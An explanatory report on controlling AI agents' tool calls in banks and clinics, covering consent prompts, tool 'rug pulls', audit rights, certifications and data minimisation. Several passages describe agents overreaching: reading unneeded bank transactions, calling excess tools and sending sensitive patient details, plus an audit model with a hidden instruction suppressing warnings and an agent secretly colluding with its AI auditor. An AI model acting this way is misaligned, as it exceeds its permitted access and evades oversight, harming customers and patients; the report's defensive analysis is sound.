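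Model Context Protocol's general principles require the host to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the protocol can't enforce this. Developers decide when to ask for consent, and the tool server's own labels can influence that decision. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of an application that might approve a tool automatically if a trusted server labels it read-only, but ask for confirmation if the label is "destructive". These labels are a poor guide to privacy. A car valuation tool changes nothing in the bank's records, so "read-only" is accurate, but calling it may still send a borrower's name to an unknown third party.

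Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

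An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to support making that check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But these caveats probably don't explain the whole difference.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, but 12 of 34 let the assistant read recent bank transactions that the task didn't call for. The prompts described each action in plain language and the session was short, which probably helped participants block more of the excessive actions.

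Yan also tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group that was asked to approve each action individually, yet participants in every group reported feeling highly in control.

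Unclear approval prompts are one reason user review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent also depends on how much they trust it, how much time they have and how tired they are.

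None of these studies tested bank or hospital staff, who have training and rules that the participants lacked. Even so, a bank shouldn't treat a click as proof that an employee considered the tool call. Software can block unapproved tools without asking anyone, so the bank should reserve prompts for questions an employee can answer, such as whether to send an outside translator a letter that mentions a borrower's illness.

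### When a tool changes after approval

An approval covers the tool as it was when reviewed. Afterwards, the operator can rewrite the description that the model uses to determine what to send, add fields to the schema, move the server to another address, or change the program behind the tool without changing its definition. Most changes are ordinary maintenance, but security researchers warn of the "rug pull", in which a tool turns harmful after gaining users' trust.

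Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the wording or destination changed. Under the same name, 370 servers had moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

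These percentages are high partly because they exclude servers with only one version. Across the whole registry, about a fifth of servers had changed. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the registry for 89 days and found a similar result, with three-quarters of entries never changing. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way and 3.3% changed their description.

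Both studies measured registry entries, which don't include the tool definitions that an agent reads. Those definitions seem to change more. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 515 servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and dropped another 22.1%. Changes to a tool's parameters were especially common on servers hosted online. A new parameter can let the tool accept information that nobody considered during the review.

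#### What MCP does to signal a change

According to Model Context Protocol, a server that supports change notices "should" send one when its list of tools changes, but only to clients that have subscribed. The notice prompts the client to request the list again but doesn't require anyone to approve the new version. Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol has also let servers tell clients how long they may keep a saved copy of the list, so a client may work from an old copy for a while. A tool's definition has no standard field for a version number, and a change to the program behind the tool triggers no notice if the definition stays the same.

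#### How a fingerprint works

An institution can detect changed definitions itself. When it approves a tool, it saves the full definition and arranges the text in a standard order. It then runs the text through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string called a fingerprint. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint. Each time the client receives the tool list, it calculates the fingerprint again and compares it with the approved one. If they differ, the client blocks the tool, and a reviewer compares the saved and new text to see what changed.

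Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* calculates the fingerprint from a tool's description and schema. A bank should also include the labels that can determine whether a prompt appears, and the server's address, because without the address it would miss moves like the 370 that Kraishan found. A proposal submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, would have authors sign their tool definitions, which would help show who wrote them.

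A fingerprint of a tool's definition can't detect a change in the tool's behaviour. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 real tools over eleven weeks while holding their version numbers fixed, and seven began to give different responses. Its method records a tool's answers to test requests at approval and later checks whether the tool still gives the same answers. This could catch an income tool that starts calculating earnings differently, but not one that returns the right figure and also sends the borrower's details to an advertiser.

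### A translation tool added after signing

In the loan-servicing example, suppose the bank signs with its agent's supplier in January and the supplier adds a translation company's tool in March. If the bank runs the host application, its client blocks the tool because the tool has no approved fingerprint. The bank then asks the supplier who operates the tool and which companies will receive the letters.

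An Indian bank that has outsourced loan servicing must review the arrangement and approve the company before its supplier uses a translation company. A US bank can insist on approval only if it negotiated such a clause. A clinic couldn't insist on approval under HIPAA alone, but its supplier would need a business associate contract with the translation company.

The bank also checks that translation fits the purpose for which borrowers send their letters, and that the contracts forbid the company to use the letters for anything else. If the tool requests OAuth access to the whole mailbox, the bank refuses that access, because the tool needs only the text of one letter. The bank then approves the tool and records the fingerprint. A loan officer who later sees a prompt only has to decide whether to send that particular letter.

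In June the translation company adds an optional "borrower background" field to improve the tone of its translations. The fingerprint no longer matches, so the client blocks the tool until someone reviews the new field. Without that check, the model could have started filling in the field the same day.

In September the supplier switches to a cheaper translation company. The supplier's own server forwards the letters, so the tool's name, description, schema and address stay the same and the fingerprint still matches. Nothing in MCP shows that the letters now go to a different company. The bank will learn of the switch only if its contract requires the supplier to report it or ask first. If the supplier hosts the whole agent, the bank may not see the tool list either, so the contract must also require the supplier to compare the fingerprints and report any change.

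## Can audit rights reach every company behind a tool call?

Audit rights cover a company only if a contract in the chain grants them, and most published terms for agent tools do not. An auditor with access to a supplier's invoices or server settings could quickly find a change that a fingerprint misses, such as a switch to a cheaper company for translating borrowers' letters. Of the three sets of rules, only India's requires a bank to secure this access by contract, and even then the right may not cover the company that holds the letters.

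### Audit by the institution, inspection by the regulator

A bank or clinic gets its right to audit from a contract that lets it, or a firm it hires, examine a supplier's controls and records. A regulator's right to inspect can come from a statute, which the supplier can't negotiate away, or from a contract in which the supplier agrees to admit officials. An institution may therefore have no audit right over a company that its regulator can inspect. The regulator's inspection is a poor substitute for an audit because officials choose the timing and the questions.

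For IT services, paragraph 69 of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI)'s outsourcing directions requires the contract to let the bank audit, and RBI inspect, the provider and its subcontractors. The bank must also be able to see the records, "information logs", alerts and premises relevant to the service. Paragraph 71 requires the bank to audit the provider and its subcontractors regularly. If the provider is abroad, the bank must secure the same audit and inspection rights there.

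Paragraph 76 requires "unrestricted and effective access" to data and premises only at the service provider, so access to a subcontractor's office depends on the contract. RBI's narrow definition of an IT subcontractor may also exclude the translation company. The bank has a right to see only the logs "available with the service provider", so if the provider keeps no logs, the bank has nothing to review.

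For financial services, the contract must give the bank the right to audit the provider and RBI the right to inspect it. Paragraph 4(2) applies the chapter to subcontracted work with the necessary changes, so the better reading is that the payroll processor behind the income check must accept both. But the regular audits in this chapter cover how well the bank manages its outsourcing. A bank could complete the required annual review of the income-verification company without ever auditing it.

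US guidance is softer. Under the Federal Reserve text, a contract generally provides for periodic, independent audits of the third party and its "relevant subcontractors", in proportion to the risk. The bank may reserve the right to do its own audits or rely on reports from others. The agencies don't define "relevant", but the term surely covers a company that reads borrowers' letters and not one that hosts a marketing website.

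The agencies also want contracts for relevant relationships to state that the work is subject to regulatory examination. Even without that clause, they have legal authority to examine work that a third party does for a bank. The clause mainly ensures that the third party knows this before it signs.

Under HIPAA, by contrast, the regulator has stronger access rights than the clinic. Of the ten contract terms that HHS lists, one gives HHS access to the practices, books and records of every company in the chain that handles PHI, but none gives the clinic a right to audit those companies. The clinic must rely on its supplier to report breaches and forbidden disclosures, which the supplier can do only if it notices them. A large hospital group can negotiate an audit right, but a three-doctor practice probably can't.

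| Rules | Institution's right to audit | Regulator's right to inspect | Reach beyond the first company |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, IT services | Mandatory in the contract, and the bank must use it | Mandatory in the contract | Subcontractors, narrowly defined |
| India, financial services | Mandatory in the contract | Mandatory in the contract | Subcontracted parts of the work |
| US bank guidance | Recommended | Recommended in the contract, with separate legal powers | "Relevant" subcontractors |
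| HIPAA | Not required | Mandatory in the contract | Every company that handles PHI |

### Following one letter through three companies

Suppose a bank's agent, hosted by a supplier, sends a borrower's letter to a translation company's tool server. The translation company rents its language model from a third company. To trace the letter, an auditor needs a contractual right to visit each company and something to inspect there.

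#### The agent's supplier

The bank has a contract with the supplier, and large suppliers' standard terms contain audit clauses. Under Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, a customer can request reports from Anthropic's yearly outside audits. It can also pay for its own audit of Anthropic, after the two agree on scope and dates. Anthropic can refuse if a similar audit took place in the previous twelve months, unless there are signs of non-compliance or a data protection regulator requires another.

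OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, in force since January 2026, is narrower. OpenAI allows one audit a year, and only to the extent that data protection law requires it. Where that law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of its audit reports instead.

Both clauses concern data protection, but a bank often needs to audit because its banking supervisor requires it. A US bank that cites only the third-party guidance would struggle to invoke OpenAI's clause, since the guidance is not a data protection law. Neither clause provides for inspection by a banking regulator, so an Indian bank needs additional terms before relying on either.

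An examiner would have something to review at this stop, because Anthropic logs the parameters and responses of tool calls made through its connectors. In this example, the logs would include the letter and its translation, but they may not contain what the examiner needs.

#### The translation company

As with HIPAA agreements, whether flow-down applies depends on who chose the tool. It applies if the supplier engaged the translation company to deliver the supplier's own service. Anthropic promises to bind such companies to data protection duties "substantially as protective" as its own, and OpenAI promises to bind them to comparable duties. Both accept liability for these companies' failures, within the limits in their agreements.

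A flow-down clause gives the supplier audit rights over the translation company, and the bank gets only what the supplier passes back. To send its own auditor, the bank needs either a separate agreement with the translation company or a clause in the supplier's contract with that company that gives the supplier's customers the right to audit.

If a bank administrator turns on a tool from the supplier's menu, the supplier's promises about its own subcontractors don't cover it. According to OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, OpenAI neither develops nor verifies third-party apps and isn't responsible for data once an app has passed it to an outside company. Snowflake, a data platform whose customers can connect external tool servers, also leaves customers to check whether a server is trustworthy.

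Suppliers have contracts with the makers of listed tools, and some of these include a right to review or test the tools. Toolmakers that join Anthropic's directory authorise Anthropic to review and test their software at any time, and the directory policy requires them to provide a test account with sample data. IBM reserves the right to test the connection to tools in its agent catalogue. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* are a separate agreement between OpenAI and its app developers.

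These contracts mainly protect the supplier. The companies best placed to check thousands of tools have the right to do so but no duty. Anthropic has no obligation to monitor listed tools, and its right to test them doesn't pass to its customers. Mistral AI's *Connectors terms* require a connector's maker to cover Mistral's losses from certain claims, but that doesn't help a bank find out where a letter went.

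#### What tool servers' own terms offer

Hootsuite's *MCP Server Terms* (June 2026) show how little a tool's operator can promise. Hootsuite, which sells software for managing social media, provides its tool servers "as is" and may change or remove them whenever it likes. Customers are solely responsible for everything that happens through the servers, including actions they didn't authorise. The terms contain no right to audit, no promise to keep logs and no provision for a regulator's inspection. A large customer might have some of these in its main service agreement, but it would have to check that the agreement also covers the tool servers.

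Anaconda, a software company, forbids participants in its tool server trial to submit personal data unless Anaconda has agreed in writing, so the bank clearly can't submit the borrower's letter without that agreement. Under the *MCP Terms* of ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company, a customer without a signed agreement accepts the terms by enabling or using an MCP feature. The bank could therefore enter a contract before anyone there has checked it for an audit clause.

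GrowByData's *MCP Connector* terms suggest that even small companies can offer some audit evidence if they design for it. GrowByData records each decision to authorise its connector, including what the user saw, when, and from which internet address, and keeps the record for audit purposes. The record covers permission to connect, so it wouldn't show where each piece of data went afterwards. These few sets of terms can't establish what is typical, but they differ enough that a bank has to read each tool's terms separately.

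#### The company behind the tool

The bank has no contract with the company that supplies the language model for the translation. An audit right would have to pass through two agreements that the bank didn't sign, and either could omit it. Anthropic's directory policy shortens some chains by requiring toolmakers to own or control the endpoints (network addresses) their software connects to, with an exception for plugins. That discourages simple relays, but a company can still rent a model or database behind an address it owns.

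The model company may also have few records to show an auditor. It might receive a paragraph of text with no sign that it came from a bank, translate it and delete it within seconds. Quick deletion is good for the borrower's privacy, but it means an auditor can check only how the company has set up its deletion, not what happened to this particular letter.

### What a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate covers

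Institutions often accept an outside report instead of doing their own audit. The most common in the United States is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), in which an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's controls. The company describes the system that the accountants will examine. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. For a Type I report, the accountants assess the design of the controls on one date, and for a Type II report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period of months.

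An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate confirms that a company's information security management meets an international standard. It applies within a stated scope, which may be the whole company or a single product. It is evidence that the company has a process for finding and treating risks, but the certifier may not have examined a particular tool.

Either document can be genuine and still not cover the tool the agent called. Suppose the translation company's SOC 2 report covers its website for the year to June, and the company launched its tool server in September. The tool server is then outside both the system and the period the accountants examined. The report may also "carve out" the company that supplies the language model, meaning the accountants mention its role without testing its controls. If the translation company chose a report that covers only security, the accountants may not have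 tested its promises about how it uses letters.

SOC 2 reports also commonly list controls that customers have to operate, such as limiting who can use the service. The report's conclusions depend on those controls, so a bank can't rely on the report to cover an agent that sends whole loan files to the tool without access restrictions.

The US agencies anticipated part of this problem in the Federal Reserve text, under which a bank may consider whether a report's scope and results are relevant to the activity it is buying. RBI lets a bank rely on globally recognised certificates for IT services instead of its own audits if the risk allows, but the bank remains responsible for making sure the controls work. For cloud services, RBI also lists subjects that audits and certificates should cover where applicable, including log review and change management. Change management is especially useful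 for agent tools because it covers how a company tests and approves updates that can change what a tool collects.

A bank should therefore ask for the full report and look for the tool server in the system description, which a summary may leave out. Anthropic's terms offer the reports themselves where available, while OpenAI's allow it to provide a summary instead. In its 2025 security terms, OpenAI also promises "summary details" of its yearly outside reviews, which include SOC 2 Type II.

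### How much an audit of an agent proves

An audit can satisfy the contract and still miss the fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading each audit of an agent from 0 to 3 on three questions:

- Who controls the auditor? Self-review scores 0, and an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays scores 3.
- How much technology do the auditor and the agent share? An AI auditor built on the same model and tools scores 0, because it is likely to have the same blind spots.
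- Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? An agent's own account scores 0, and ordinary logs that a provider controls score 1. Logs that an outside witness has sealed against later changes score 2. A score of 3 also requires proof that the provider didn't fabricate the records in the first place.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores. An auditor appointed by a regulator would score 0 if it used the same model as the agent it was checking.

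Ghanem and Al-Bander explored the idea with a mathematical model of an agent that checks invoices. They considered four faults: a hidden instruction that makes the agent suppress a warning, a duplicate invoice with a changed payee, an employee who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the agent and an AI auditor. The model gives the chance that an audit finds and reports a fault that the agent missed:

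chance of detection = chance that the auditor reports what it finds × chance that it catches the fault × 1 if the records can reveal the fault, or 0 if they can't

A bank's internal audit team might check the provider's logs with a second agent built on the same model as the first. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that such a team reports 60% of what it finds and that 90% of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's, which leaves the second agent a 9.9% chance of catching a fault the first one missed. The team's chance of catching and reporting such a fault is therefore 0.6 × 0.099 × 1, or 5.9%, for the two faults that ordinary logs can reveal, and zero for the other two.

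The calculated results cover eight kinds of audit and all 64 combinations of scores. Five of the eight kinds show how the scores interact.

| Audit | Scores (control, technology, evidence) | Average detection | Detection of the hardest fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 3.0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model, sealed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Auditor appointed by a regulator, different technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 46.5% | 0% |
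| Internal team, different technology, strongest evidence | 1, 3, 3 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| External firm, different technology, strongest evidence | 2, 3, 3 | 83.7% | 77.3% |

These figures come from a model whose inputs Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from audits of real agents. The 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when they vary the two inputs behind it. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% under a less generous assumption about how independent the best technology is. The zeros come from the assumption that ordinary logs can't reveal certain faults, so they are more a premise of the model than a finding.

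The premise is reasonable for tool companies, though, and it means that a bank might win the right to audit the translation company, hire an outside firm to do it and still end up reading logs that the translation company could have edited. The bank may then gain more by negotiating for better evidence than for a second visit.

The three scores are more useful than the overall grade. Audits with an overall grade of 1 ranged from 0% to 51.6% on the hardest fault, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three scores.

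They also separate whether a record is authentic from how much it covers. They cite the verification company Certisyn, which applied their scheme to its own register of 3,413 web addresses. It had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped at exactly its size limit. A digital seal on such a record would be valid even though the record described only the beginning of the page. The proposed remedy is to state with each important record whether the reading finished, which population the record came from and what the auditor left out. A bank could ask for the same statement with a sample of tool calls, for much the same reason that it checks the scope of a SOC 2 report.

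### Thousands of small tools

The practical case against audit rights over every toolmaker is strong. The public MCP registry that Kraishan examined lists thousands of servers, many of which may belong to individuals or very small companies. If a toolmaker had 500 regulated customers and each used a yearly audit right, it would face about two audits every working day. A sensible toolmaker would refuse such customers, leaving banks with a few large companies that can afford a compliance department. The audits would also go out of date quickly because developers change their tools so often.

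Risk tiers remove much of the audit burden. Both the Federal Reserve text and RBI's rules on IT audits let the effort vary with the risk, so a tool that only converts dates doesn't need an audit. The tier should depend on what the agent can send to the tool as well as on the tool's purpose.

Shared audits help where many institutions use the same company. RBI allows institutions to pool their auditors or jointly hire an outside one, as long as each makes sure the result meets its own contract. US banks can also collaborate on due diligence and monitoring, within antitrust law, and may gain bargaining power by negotiating contracts as a group. If they use an assessment company for this, that company becomes another third party to manage.

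Pooled audits suit a large agent supplier or income-verification company much better than a hobbyist with two bank customers. RBI's permission for them appears only in its chapter on IT services, so it doesn't clearly extend to an income check that counts as a financial service. For such a check, a bank can at least use its contractual right to copies of audit reports that others have made.

The list of approved tools, already the remedy for tools chosen at run time, is also the most useful measure here because it reduces the number of companies to audit. A bank doesn't need audit rights over thousands of servers if its agent can call only twelve. Anthropic lets administrators limit connectors to a chosen set, although it doesn't build a separate directory for each organisation. Some frustrated staff may look for ways around the list.

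For the tools that remain, the bank can reserve full audits for breaches or other signs of non-compliance. The translation company would provide a report that covers its tool server, give notice when it changes its own suppliers, and accept an audit in those cases. Anthropic's terms already relax their limit of one audit a year in such cases. A small toolmaker could accept this clause without expecting 500 audit visits. If it refuses even that, the bank can keep borrowers' letters away from the tool.

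## How much data may an agent pass to a tool?

All three sets of rules are meant to limit the use of customer and patient data to the work being done, but only India's directions and HIPAA restrict how much data an institution may hand over. Institutions have usually applied such limits by job, so a receptionist can open some records and a nurse can open more. An agent has no comparable job; for each request, it collects data from several systems and decides what to send. Researchers who tested agents found that the agents regularly read and sent more data than the task needed.

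### What the three standards require

Under paragraph 24 of the Reserve Bank of India's outsourcing directions, a service provider may access customer information only where it needs that information "to perform the outsourced function". Paragraph 64(1) sets a similar limit for IT providers that access data in the bank's own systems, and requires controls against misuse. For cloud services, paragraph 92(viii) also requires "least privileges", which means an account has only the permissions its work requires. An account used only to look up loan balances, for example, should not have permission to change them.

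"Function" is a broad word. Loan servicing as a whole might justify access to the full loan file, but translating one letter does not. Under paragraph 69, an IT service contract must require the provider to give details of the customer data it captures, processes and stores. The bank can compare those details with what each task needed.

HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard is in sections 164.502(b) and 164.514(d) of the Privacy Rule. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* explains that a clinic must take reasonable steps to use, disclose and request only the minimum PHI needed for its purpose. For internal use, the clinic's policies must identify which people or classes of people need access, and to which PHI. A standard protocol is enough for routine disclosures, but the clinic must review each non-routine disclosure individually against criteria it has set.

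Booking an appointment is routine, so a clinic can write one protocol for it and build that into its software. Sending protected health information to a tool the agent has just found is hard to call routine, so a person would have to review the disclosure first.

The minimum necessary standard does not apply when a clinic discloses PHI to a healthcare provider for treatment, or when a provider requests it for treatment. If the clinic's agent refers a patient to a cardiologist, it may send the cardiologist more than the minimum. The company that hosts the clinic's calendar is a business associate, not a provider, so the exemption doesn't cover what the agent sends there. It also doesn't cover the records the agent reads inside the clinic, because reading them is a use, not a disclosure.

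A clinic may also reasonably rely on a professional at a business associate who states that a request covers only the minimum data necessary. A toolmaker would have a weak argument that its tool's schema amounts to such a statement, since the tool can work without any field the schema marks as optional.

These limits are current as of early December 2026. On 19 November, HHS published amendments to the Privacy Rule that take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. HHS says the amendments address standards that may discourage care coordination, so a clinic should check the new text before it finalizes its protocols.

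Under HIPAA's Security Rule (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*), a clinic must limit access to systems that hold electronic PHI to "persons or software programs" with access rights. It must also give each user a unique name or number and verify the identity of whoever seeks access.

US bank guidance limits what the recipient may do with customer information, but leaves the bank to decide how much to send as part of its own risk management. According to the Federal Reserve's text, contracts generally bar a third party and its subcontractors from using or disclosing this information beyond what the contracted activity or the law requires. A translation company that receives a whole loan file but uses it only to translate one letter complies with such a clause.

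### Why agents fit these limits badly

A receptionist may have permission to open a patient's whole record, but she normally uses her judgement to look only at the page she needs and type a few items into the booking form. Pillsbury warns that tool servers often expose more data than a query requires, and that a model will use whatever context it can access. In its example, a model drafting a client summary for a lawyer could draw on billing records and human resources files in the same system. This slightly overstates the problem, since models do leave things out, but an institution can't rely on them to do so.

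Agents also combine data. A clinic's agent might read a prescription, a calendar entry and an insurance query, and infer that a patient is pregnant, which none of the three systems records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources with no measurements of its own, identifies this kind of inference as one of two main unsolved problems in controlling agents. The other is checking each call reliably at the moment it is made. RBI's ban on commingling doesn't solve the inference problem, because it keeps one bank's data apart from another's but doesn't restrict combining several facts about one borrower.

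The third difficulty is that an agent often logs in to other systems through a single service account, whoever is asking. A receptionist who may not open psychiatric notes could then ask the agent about them and get an answer, because the agent's account has access. Security researchers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Tool servers can make the problem worse. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) cites earlier research which found that servers commonly reuse a saved authorisation regardless of who is calling. Such sharing is also hard to reconcile with HIPAA's requirement that each user have a unique identifier.

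### How much agents can reach, read and send

Many agents start with more access than they need. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) found that MCP applications frequently ran with excessive privileges, partly because they serve as general-purpose intermediaries, which makes it hard for developers to predict what each one will need. *SkillScope* (2026) found the same problem in agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code. It counted 2,211 skills with over-privileged behaviour in the "tools" category alone.

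According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a user who connects an agent to the code-hosting service GitHub with one common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, which work in every code repository the user can access. Of these tools, 16 can make changes. The agent needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues in one repository.

Access an agent never uses does less harm, so it matters how much agents actually read. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 720 requests in eight areas, including banking and healthcare. Each area had six tools, and the researchers had worked out the smallest set that would satisfy each request. Every model called too many tools, from 1.18 to 2.39 times the number needed. The model with the lowest figure also left out more necessary tools than any other model, so it was probably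 calling fewer tools in general rather than choosing them more carefully.

The wording of the request made the largest difference. The models called almost no extra tools when requests were precise, but called 2.7 times as many tools as needed when requests were vague. This is a problem for clinics, because patients don't write precise requests.

The test used a strict standard that counted any tool the user's literal words didn't call for as excess, even if the result might have been helpful. But when people judged 340 of the extra calls, they considered 71% unwanted and only 12% wanted. The minimum necessary rule allows only what the purpose requires, so a helpful extra look at a patient's medication list could still break it.

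The best figures on the data that agents send come from a smaller test. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gave three models 20 everyday tasks, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained at least one sensitive item that the tool didn't need. When the researchers told the models to minimise sensitive data and gave examples, the share was still between 36% and 76%. All three models titled a calendar entry "Couples Counseling with Dr. Patricia Hoffman", although "Appointment" would have been enough.

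These models were from 2024, and newer ones may send less data. But most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested were much newer and still read too much, so a clinic shouldn't assume that an upgrade will fix this.

### One booking, field by field

Suppose a patient asks a clinic's scheduling agent to move her visit, and an outside company hosts the clinic's calendar. The table compares an agent with broad permissions to one with narrow permissions. The numbers are illustrative, and a real patient record has many more fields.

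| Part of the patient record | Fields in the record | Fields the booking needs | Broad: agent reads | Broad: agent sends | Narrow: agent reads | Narrow: agent sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: record number, name, date of birth, sex | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Contact: mobile number, email, home address, emergency contact | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Appointments: clinician, visit length, preferred times, past visits | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
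| Clinical: diagnoses, medications, allergies, test results, notes, immunisations, family history | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment: insurer, policy number, Social Security number, employer, balance | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 4 | 24 | 11 | 6 | 4 |

The booking needs the record number, the clinician, the length of the visit and the patient's preferred times. With broad permissions, the agent reads all 24 fields. The model fills the calendar tool's optional fields, including one for notes, with the patient's name, date of birth, mobile number, insurer, diagnosis, medications and latest test result, so seven of the 11 fields it sends are unnecessary.

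With narrow permissions, the agent also reads the patient's name and date of birth to confirm that it has the right person, but it sends only the four fields. The clinic therefore needs separate limits on what the agent reads and what it sends. The limit on reading matters even if the agent sends nothing extra, because an outside model provider would see 24 fields with broader permissions and six with narrow ones.

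A count of fields doesn't measure how sensitive they are, and a diagnosis is more sensitive than an insurer's name. Even the narrow version can suggest that the patient has cancer if the clinician is an oncologist. The clinic could send a calendar number instead of the clinician's name, but this protects little if the calendar company already knows whose calendar it is.

### How to narrow what an agent can read and send

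The clinic can move from the broad case to the narrow one by applying four controls in the order below. If a supplier hosts the agent, the clinic has to require these controls in the contract.

#### Give each agent its own identity

The clinic first registers the scheduling agent as a separate user, with a named owner, a list of permitted tools and an end date. Surapani and colleagues recommend that an institution reapprove the agent whenever it gains a tool or a tool's description changes. They also warn that staff will set up agents without telling anyone if registration is burdensome.

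The calendar can't determine from an agent's identity whom the agent is acting for, so each request should also identify the employee or patient behind it. The records system can then refuse to release anything the receptionist herself may not see, including the psychiatric notes.

#### Set permissions for each task

Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege into five levels. For the booking, they would work as follows:

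- **Tools:** the agent can see the calendar tool but not the billing tool.
- **Calls:** it can use the calendar tool only at a step that requires it.
- **Arguments:** it can name only this patient and the permitted fields.
- **Results:** the calendar returns free slots without other patients' names.
- **Delegation:** any second agent that helps gets no more access than its part of the task requires.

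Ordinary OAuth permissions are too coarse to enforce most limits on the data an agent may pass to a tool. A permission such as "files.read" doesn't specify which files the program may read, or why.

A tool list that is even slightly too generous gives limited protection. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models a list of exactly the tools each request needed, the excess disappeared and the models still called 95% of the necessary tools. When the researchers added spare tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to the number added.

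The researchers could write exact lists because they already knew the right answers. A clinic is in nearly the same position with bookings, which it handles every day, but not with unusual requests. For those, the agent can ask a question before it reads anything. In the tests, asking reduced excess data almost as much as an exact list did. It also lowered the completion score, but mainly because nobody was there to answer.

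A task sometimes has no single minimum permission. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) compared the permissions that Google and Microsoft publish for their services and found cases where either of two permissions is enough for a task and neither is a narrower version of the other. Microsoft's ratings of how powerful its permissions are don't always settle the choice, because both may have the same rating. Since HIPAA requires only reasonable steps, a clinic can probably defend either choice if it records its reasons.

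#### Issue credentials that expire

A credential that works for months gives the agent access between tasks, and gives the same access to anyone who steals it. The alternative is to issue a credential when the agent needs one:

1. The agent's software proves its identity to the clinic's access system.
2. The access system checks the patient, the task and the tool.
3. It issues a token that allows one change to this patient's appointments and expires after, say, five minutes.
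4. The client attaches the token to the call.

The login in the first step should carry no right to patient data, or it could open any patient's record. The access system should also cancel the token once the booking is complete, instead of relying on the expiry time alone. If the booking takes twenty seconds, the token would otherwise stay valid for more than four minutes afterwards.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) shows how far real systems can be from this. It describes nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company. A security scan on 11 March 2026 found 12 keys in one agent's start-up file, including credentials for GitHub and for the service that ran its AI model. Two agents stored their credentials in files that other users of the same machine could read. The company fixed all four of the scan's high-severity findings the same day. Six of the nine machines had no finding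 above low severity.

Maiti's remedy has four layers. A separate program holds the keys and adds them to outgoing requests, so the agent never has them. Each agent runs in an isolated environment and can connect only to approved internet addresses. The software also labels outside content as untrusted before the model reads it. Maiti considers labelling the weakest layer because it depends on the model following instructions.

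Maiti's account is better evidence of the problem than of the remedy. The full design was not yet in place when he wrote, so he couldn't report how well it worked in production. He describes a 90-day deployment, but the events he dates span only five weeks. He counted exposed credentials and unsafe settings but didn't measure how much patient data the agents sent to tools. A list of approved addresses would block calls to an unknown travel-time tool, but the agent could still send a diagnosis to the approved calendar company.

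The scanner was itself an AI agent with access to all nine machines. Maiti acknowledges that this made it the most valuable target in the group and suggests that future designs could use an ordinary scanning program. That seems the better choice for a job as predictable as searching files for keys.

#### Filter the fields before the call

The last control is a filter that runs after the model has filled in the arguments of a tool call and before the client sends them. It compares each field with the list for that tool and task. It can delete a field, replace a value with a harmless one, or make a value less precise, for example by reducing a street address to a city. If it can't make the call safe, it should block the call.

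Li and Xu built such a filter and scored each call before and after:

privacy cost = sum, over all sensitive items, of sensitivity × exposure × necessity

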